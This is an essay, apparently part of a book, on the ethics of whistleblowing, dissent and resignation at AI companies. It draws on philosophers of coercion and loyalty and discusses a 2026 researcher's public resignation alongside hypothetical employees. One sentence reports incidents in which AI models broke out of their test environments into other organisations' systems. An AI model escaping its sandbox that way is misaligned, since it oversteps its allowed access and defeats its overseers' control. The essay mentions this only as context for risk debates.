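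The economist Tyler Cowen disagreed with Anderson when she first gave the lectures that became the book. Cowen (2015), in *Tanner lecture comment*, wanted practical trade-offs to be central to the argument and to shape the philosophy. Protecting objectors does involve trade-offs, since a company that could never remove a persistent objector would make decisions slowly and might avoid hiring anyone who seemed likely to object. These drawbacks are a serious reason against a broad law, but a weaker reason to think that a particular manager treated Ruth fairly, because he could have kept her without adopting any general rule.

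The third premise is too broad as stated. Suppose a vaccine maker's head of patient safety honestly comes to believe that all vaccines are poison because of a few online videos. The company may surely replace her. Her belief must be reasonable as well as honest. Her other conduct also matters, because if she refuses to do her ordinary work until she gets her way, the company may be responding to the refusal rather than the opinion.

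A narrower and more defensible premise is that it is wrong to punish someone for raising a serious danger on reasonable grounds and in a suitable way. Ruth's email seems to qualify, because she had test results and wrote privately to three people who could act on them. If the company fired her for that email, it wronged her and also harmed people who were not party to her contract. Users would have lost someone who was looking out for them, and her colleagues would have learned to keep quiet about their own results.

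### Taking her at her word

The company might say that it never punished Ruth, because she offered to leave. This argument has some merit. If a company could never accept such an offer, employees could threaten to leave without risk, and a manager who treats every such threat as a bluff does not take employees seriously. If an engineer writes that she will leave on Friday unless the company doubles her budget, the company does not wrong her by letting her leave that day, even if she was bluffing.

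But the manager's moral responsibility depends more on what he believed than on which of her words he can later quote. If he thought she was opening a negotiation and announced her resignation anyway, he used the ambiguity to get rid of her without admitting that the decision was his. He could have asked in one short email whether she meant to resign. It also helps to consider what he would have done if a colleague he wanted to keep had written the same words.

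Even someone who offers to leave agrees only to the terms she offers. When Timnit Gebru proposed working out an end date, she was not agreeing to leave that day. Ruth's email was less an offer than a warning about what she would feel morally bound to do if the company launched the chatbot unchanged.

A manager who tells colleagues that the employee resigned, knowing that she did not, commits a separate wrong. The lie misleads colleagues about how the company treats objectors, and it forces her to contradict her former employer to explain her own career.

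### Pressure and consent

Companies also rely on consent when a departing employee has signed an agreement. Whether her consent counts depends partly on whether the company coerced her. In *Coercion* (1987), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that to be coercive, a proposal must be wrong to make and must leave the other person no reasonable choice but to give in.

A hard choice alone is therefore not coercion. A patient who will die unless she consents to surgery has no reasonable alternative, but the surgeon has not threatened her, and her consent is valid. A robber does threaten his victim, because she is entitled to keep both her money and her life. A proposal is a threat rather than an offer if refusing it would leave a person worse off than she has a right to be.

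OpenAI's old exit terms look like a threat under this test, because employees had already earned the equity they stood to lose. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign does not show that refusing was a reasonable choice for everyone.

Nadia's $60,000 looks more like an offer, because the company did not owe her severance and she keeps all her claims if she says no. That changes if the company cut her position because she had reported the missing protocol. It would then be like someone who slashes a driver's tyres and sells her a lift. Nadia should still have had her salary, and the company would be using a need it had wrongly created.

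"Resign today or we will fire you" offers an employee a more dignified exit if the company may fairly fire her, but it is a threat if firing her would be wrong. Critics of Wertheimer's approach object that one has to know what is wrong before one can say what is coercive, so an appeal to coercion cannot settle a dispute about whether the firing was wrong. The objection is fair, but the test still shows which facts matter.

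An agreement can also be unfair without coercion. Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that one side can exploit the other even in a deal that both freely accept and gain from. Suppose an engineer on a work visa has 60 days to find a new job or leave the country. Her company knows this and offers her two weeks' pay to stay silent for life. Even if she is right to accept, the company may have taken unfair advantage of her.

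### Four combinations of law and blame

| | Blameworthy | Hardly blameworthy, or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful | A manager cuts Nadia's position because she reported the missing suicide-prevention protocol, and calls it a reorganisation. | Colleagues shun Lena after her report. Her manager, hoping to spare her, moves her to a friendlier team where promotion is unlikely. |
| Lawful | An executive fires Ruth for her email about lonely users without reading her tests. | A company studies an engineer's objection, explains why it will launch anyway, and offers her other work. She declines all of it, and they part with severance and no promise of silence. |

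Lena's manager was kind, but he may still have violated Section 1102.5, which does not require ill will, because her report plainly contributed to a move that damaged her prospects. He deserves some blame, since he could have asked her what she wanted or dealt with the colleagues. But he deserves far less than the executive who fired Ruth, even though that executive broke no law.

Small changes in the facts can move a case to another part of the table. If the executive had read Ruth's tests and asked a second researcher, who found a basic error, he would have had a reason to doubt her work. Firing her over one mistaken email would still be harsh, but easier to defend. If Lena's manager had privately welcomed getting her away from the launch, his concern for her would look more like an excuse.

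A company can be to blame for its product without being to blame for an employee's departure. In the case of the engineer who declined other work, the people who launched the product may deserve severe blame if it turns out to be as dangerous as she warned, but they did give her a hearing and did not punish her.

### What a company owes the people it hired to find risks

A safety researcher who objects to a chatbot may just be doing what the company pays her to do, whereas an accountant who objects to it is volunteering an opinion. The company also profits from having the researcher, because regulators and customers trust a developer more if it employs people to look for problems. Firing her for finding one is like firing an auditor for discovering that money is missing, and it is worse if the company continues to advertise its safety work.

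Thompson argues that people who oversee an organisation need independence and knowledge, and these two needs can guide how an AI company organises its testing. To be independent, a tester should not have her pay set by the head of the product or her bonus tied to the launch date. To know enough, she needs access to the model, earlier results and incident reports. Thompson warns that these needs conflict, since the people who know an organisation best tend to be friends with those they are supposed to check. A company could reduce the problem by pairing its own researchers with outside evaluators.

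The company also owes her an answer. Before the launch, someone with authority over it should read her findings and tell her what the company will do about them and why. The company does not have to agree with her, and she has no right to veto the launch unless the company gave her one. If she leaves, it should describe her departure truthfully and not pay her to keep quiet about dangers to the public. The company may disband its safety team, but it must then stop telling customers that it has one.

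In return, the company can fairly ask her to report good test results as well as bad ones, and to say how sure she is. It can expect her to protect model weights and users' conversations, and to accept that someone else makes the final decision after giving her a real hearing. It may also ask her to raise problems internally first, although that request is only as reasonable as the internal process. If nobody read her last three reports, the company has little ground to complain when she takes her concerns to someone else.

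## What employees owe when they object, stay or leave

An employee whose company ignores her warnings may be entitled to take them outside the company. Whether she must do so, and whether she can ethically keep working there, depends on what she knows, how her work contributes to the danger and what speaking up would achieve. A resignation in September 2026 raised all of these questions.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

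Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training an AI model. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but felt they had to get there first because they believed no rival would be as careful. He urged other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or call for different conditions.

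Coxon also claimed that executives who sound sensible in the press "express fear privately", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

Anthropic responded mildly. *'Gambling with our lives'*, by Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, reports that when asked for comment, the company pointed to a follow-up post in which Hubinger explained that present models had little chance of gaining such power. Five days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026). They agreed more about the danger than about the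 remedy. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wanted to pace development without halting training.

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) lists proposals for a compulsory kill switch, a select committee and a pause on advanced AI. House leaders showed little urgency, and one senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong". Senator Ted Cruz said he was preparing a bill on catastrophic risks with colleagues, but one of them had already been working on it in July, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to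 improve safety*), but it might have done so even if Coxon had stayed.

Coxon is not reported to have alleged retaliation. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his stock would have vested. That was a real sacrifice, but he chose the date, and nobody threatened to take back anything he had earned. OpenAI had made that threat to Daniel Kokotajlo.

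### When speaking out becomes a duty

In the early 1980s the business ethicist Richard De George proposed what became the standard test for whistleblowing. One of his main examples was the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. He thought an employee may go public if three conditions hold:

- The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
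- She has reported the threat to her immediate superior and made her moral concern clear.
- Her superior did nothing effective, and she has exhausted the other channels inside the company, including the board if necessary.

She has a duty to go public only if two more hold:

- She has, or can get, documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right.
- She has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary changes, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

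Ruth told her manager and two executives about her tests on lonely users. She never went to the board, but the company locked her out a week later, so she could hardly have exhausted its internal procedures. If the dependence she found does serious harm, she would be justified in going public. She probably has no duty to do so, because her results are on a laptop she can no longer use and one former researcher's word is unlikely to stop a launch.

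It seems odd that a company could free its staff from a duty to warn the public by keeping documents from them. This problem especially affects safety researchers, because their best evidence is often a test of an unreleased model, and copying the results may breach their contracts. De George's wording helps a little, because evidence an employee can obtain also counts. A researcher who can tell a regulator which test to ask for, when the company ran it and who has the results may have enough evidence, even if she takes no documents with her.

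Coxon's warning fits the test less well. He published no documents, and Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Hubinger's reply was good evidence that people at Anthropic hold this belief, but much weaker evidence that it is true. The belief was not a secret either. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad.

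De George also wrote about harm that a product *will* do, and people who fear extinction from AI mostly think it is possible, not certain. His argument could be extended to possible harms by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability, but the probability needs some evidence behind it. Otherwise, with 8 billion people alive, even a wild guess of 0.001% gives 80,000 expected deaths, far more than the Pinto killed, and anyone who can imagine a way AI could cause extinction has a stronger duty than an engineer holding crash-test results. Coxon could point to recent incidents in which models had broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. Those incidents support his general worry, but not any particular probability.

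The rule about internal channels assumes that superiors either don't know about the danger or could remove it if they chose. Coxon could hardly have told Amodei about a danger he didn't already know of. If each company races because it fears a less careful rival, no manager at one company can end the race. The rule makes much more sense for a specific failing, such as the skipped biological-risk test in Lena's case, which her manager could have ordered someone to run the next day.

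Coxon also had little reason to expect success. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares Coxon's posts with earlier resignations over safety. Coxon's posts passed 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew about 6 million and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in early 2026 about 1 million. Anyone going by those earlier cases would have predicted a week of attention and no change. De George's conditions therefore did not require Coxon's warning, and at most permitted it. The warning's reach does not show that it was right, since, as Lichtenberg notes, false claims can spread in the same way.

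### Complicity in a legal product

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), the philosopher Michael Davis objected that this approach treats the whistleblower like a passer-by who might rescue a stranger, and so excuses her whenever the rescue looks dangerous or likely to fail. Many whistleblowers speak when it is too late to prevent anything. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, testified about it after the shuttle broke apart, killing its crew.

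Davis argued that the duty comes from complicity. An employee must reveal what she knows if:

- she learned it through her work for an organisation she belongs to voluntarily;
- she believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing;
- she believes that her work will contribute to the wrong if she does not speak publicly;
- both beliefs are justified and true.

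On Davis's account, an employee can have a duty to speak even without documents or a good chance of success. His account is stricter in one respect than most whistleblower laws, which protect employees who make reasonable mistakes. He holds that an employee who is mistaken had no duty to speak, even if her mistake was reasonable.

On this view, building a legal product can be complicity, because Davis is concerned with moral wrongdoing rather than crime. When leaded petrol was still legal, a chemist who knew it was poisoning children and helped to sell more of it was taking part in a serious wrong. AI is a harder case because people disagree about whether building it is wrong at all. Exposing billions of people to a 10% chance of death without their agreement would be a grave wrong, even if everyone happened to survive. If the chance were one in a hundred million and the medical benefits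 were large, it might not be. Whether Coxon's former colleagues are complicit therefore depends heavily on the size of the risk, which nobody knows how to measure.

Their usual defence is that somebody less careful would build the same thing. If that means only that the harm will happen anyway, it is the excuse that Thompson rejected. A better version is that a careful leading company makes the outcome safer, for instance by showing rivals what good testing looks like. That could justify the work if it were true. But every company can believe this about itself, and each new competitor adds to the competitive pressure. As Gold and colleagues point out, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they were worried about safety there.

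An employee's role matters too. Coxon's work made models more capable, so he was directly advancing what he had come to think was wrong. Hubinger's research is meant to make them safer, although it may also reassure customers and so help the company grow. Both men told the public what they believed, as Davis requires. Yet the writer Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies from staff who had stayed more shocking than the resignation. His reaction is fair, because warning people about a danger does not by itself entitle anyone to go on creating it. Davis's theory covers what an employee must reveal, but deciding when to stop working requires some further principle.

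Davis's account also leaves out people who know a lot about a wrong but contribute little or nothing to it. Suppose a technician repairing the office network reads a message showing that the company hid a dangerous test result. His repairs add almost nothing to the wrong. But if one phone call to a regulator would protect thousands of people at little risk to himself, he should obviously make it. De George explains why better than Davis does.

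### Does she owe the company loyalty?

In *Whistleblowing and Employee Loyalty* (1985), Ronald Duska argued that nobody can owe loyalty to a company. He thought loyalty belongs to relationships in which people make sacrifices for each other without expecting a return, as friends and families do. A business exists to make money and will let an employee go once she no longer helps it do so. Critics often call employees disloyal for speaking out, but if Duska is right, an employee who exposes a danger breaks no duty of loyalty to her company.

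Robert Larmer argued in 1992 that loyalty does not have to be mutual, since a parent can be loyal to an ungrateful son. He added that a loyal person looks after the other's real interests, and that doing wrong is not in a company's real interests. On this view, a whistleblower may be a company's most loyal employee, though an executive who has to cancel a product as a result is unlikely to agree.

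Wim Vandekerckhove and Ronald Commers suggested in 2004 that employees should be loyal to an organisation's stated values, not to its managers. This idea is easy to apply to AI companies because they publish many of their values. Lena was loyal in this sense when she reported that her company had skipped a test it had promised. Coxon's case is harder, because Anthropic's stated purpose includes building advanced AI safely, and he objected to doing this in a race.

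Duska seems right that employees don't owe loyalty to companies, but an employee still has obligations to keep her promises and to be fair to her colleagues, who may have trusted her for years. Most of what people call disloyalty to a firm is a broken promise or unfairness to colleagues, and it is clearer to judge it as such.

### Accuracy, fairness and confidences

In 1980 the philosopher Sissela Bok described whistleblowing as a mixture of dissent, breach of loyalty and accusation. Because whistleblowers are dissenting, they must get the facts right. Because they are breaching loyalty, they should try other remedies first, and because they are accusing people, they must treat those people fairly.

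Coxon's thread was open to criticism on accuracy. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, but told Mills the next day that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. In an interview with WIRED, he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). These statements can all be true, because a company can be more careful than its competitors and still act irresponsibly by taking part in the race. But someone who read only the thread could easily have thought that he had seen Anthropic compromise safety. One more sentence would have prevented that, and many more people saw the thread than the interviews.

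Forlini (2026) criticised him for not saying what anyone should do about the danger. This is a little harsh, since besides the temporary ban, he proposed that Anthropic and OpenAI start by agreeing limits on AI that improves itself. In any case, someone who sees a danger should warn the people it threatens, even if she can't fix it.

Fairness to colleagues is harder when the evidence is what they said in private. Coxon named nobody, which protected people who had spoken to him in confidence but also cast suspicion on any executive who had sounded calm in interviews. Hubinger and others then chose to speak for themselves, which was the best outcome.

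Confidentiality is a moral duty as well as a contractual one, because other people rely on it. Users trust the company with their conversations, colleagues need to think aloud in meetings, and everyone is safer if instructions for making a pathogen stay secret. None of these reasons justifies hiding a danger from the people exposed to it. A promise of secrecy gives way when keeping it would let serious harm come to others, much as a promise to lend a friend a car does when he turns up drunk. Even then, an employee should reveal only what she must, and only to whoever can best act on it. Ruth could describe the pattern she found without releasing any user's messages.

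### Whether to leave or stay

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave (exit) or complain (voice). Loyalty makes them put off leaving and complain for longer. The possibility of exit strengthens voice, because managers listen to people they might lose. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most tend to leave first, and they are often the ones who would have complained most effectively. For example, a safety team of ten may stop objecting to launches after its three most worried members leave.

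Hirschman also saw that people can leave an organization and still be harmed by its failures. Parents who move their children to a private school still live in a town with bad public schools. An AI researcher who resigns because she fears AI could kill everyone would still die if it did. Resigning ends her part in the work, which may be all she must do to stop being complicit, but she has to do more if she also wants to reduce the danger.

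Coxon both left and spoke out, and he gave up little influence by leaving, since he was fairly junior and had been there only four months. Hubinger would lose much more influence if he left. His decision to stay also made Coxon's warning stronger, because the public heard the person in charge of the problem agree that nobody had solved it. paddo thinks this confirmation is why the thread spread, while Lichtenberg gives more weight to public anger about data centres. Either way, employees who stay can help without giving up much by confirming a colleague's public statement when they know it is true. They can also speak out together. By July 2026, more than 1,300 people at the leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for tools to slow down automated AI development.

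Hirschman observed that when an organisation can do great harm, its members may feel more bound to stay the worse it behaves, to prevent something worse. He was thinking partly of American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. An alignment researcher can fall into the same trap, because every alarming result is also a reason the company needs her. She can guard against this by writing down in advance what would make her leave, such as the company releasing a model that failed a particular test, and giving a friend a copy.

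### Threatening to resign

An employee's threat to resign is not coercion by Alan Wertheimer's standard, because the company has no right to her work and she does no wrong by withholding it. The threat can still be dishonest or unfair. If an engineer says she will leave unless the company reruns a test within two weeks, and she means it, she is giving her managers accurate information about the consequences of their decision. If she is bluffing, she is deceiving them, even in a good cause, and they will be slower to believe the next person who means it. An employee who threatens to walk out on launch night unless she is promoted, knowing that only she can run the monitoring system, is using users' safety as leverage for her own benefit.

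What an employee demands also matters. Timnit Gebru told Google she would leave unless it identified everyone it had consulted about her paper. She had a good reason, because researchers find it hard to answer anonymous critics. But the reviewers may have expected to stay anonymous, and meeting her demand would have revealed their names to her. She could have asked for the full criticisms without the names, which would have met most of her need, and Google could have offered them itself.

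Threats to quit work best when many employees make them together, whether or not the employees are right. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back, and he returned within days. The employees won because OpenAI could not run without them, which would have been just as true if the board had been right.

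### When legal and moral advice conflict

A lawyer's job is to protect the client, so she will usually advise an employee to report a violation confidentially to one of the recipients listed in the statute. A different course may better serve the people in danger, whom the lawyer does not represent.

If Anthropic had fired Coxon for posting the same thread while he still worked there, he would probably have had no claim under section 1102.5 or SB 53, because he addressed the public. Telling his manager would have been safer but would have achieved almost nothing. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that he warned New York's city council on 5 October that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. One bill before the council would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic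 researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The bill would apply to reported violations, so a warning like his would not earn him a share.

Lena faced the same conflict on a smaller scale. The law protected her email to a manager who may have wanted the test skipped, but she lost her job for sending a file to an evaluator who could have used it. She might have done nearly as much good by reporting the missing test to the Attorney General and letting the state demand the records, though this takes time. If the launch is months away, she should take that protected route because the delay would do little harm. Her legal safety is a weaker reason to wait if the launch is tomorrow and she has strong evidence that people will be hurt.

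How much an employee must risk also depends on how well she could withstand the consequences. Speaking out has damaged some careers, so an engineer with savings and three job offers can fairly be expected to do more than a contractor whose visa depends on the job. Someone who stays silent because she needs her salary to pay the rent has at least a partial excuse, and a much better one than the managers who made the protected reporting channels useless.
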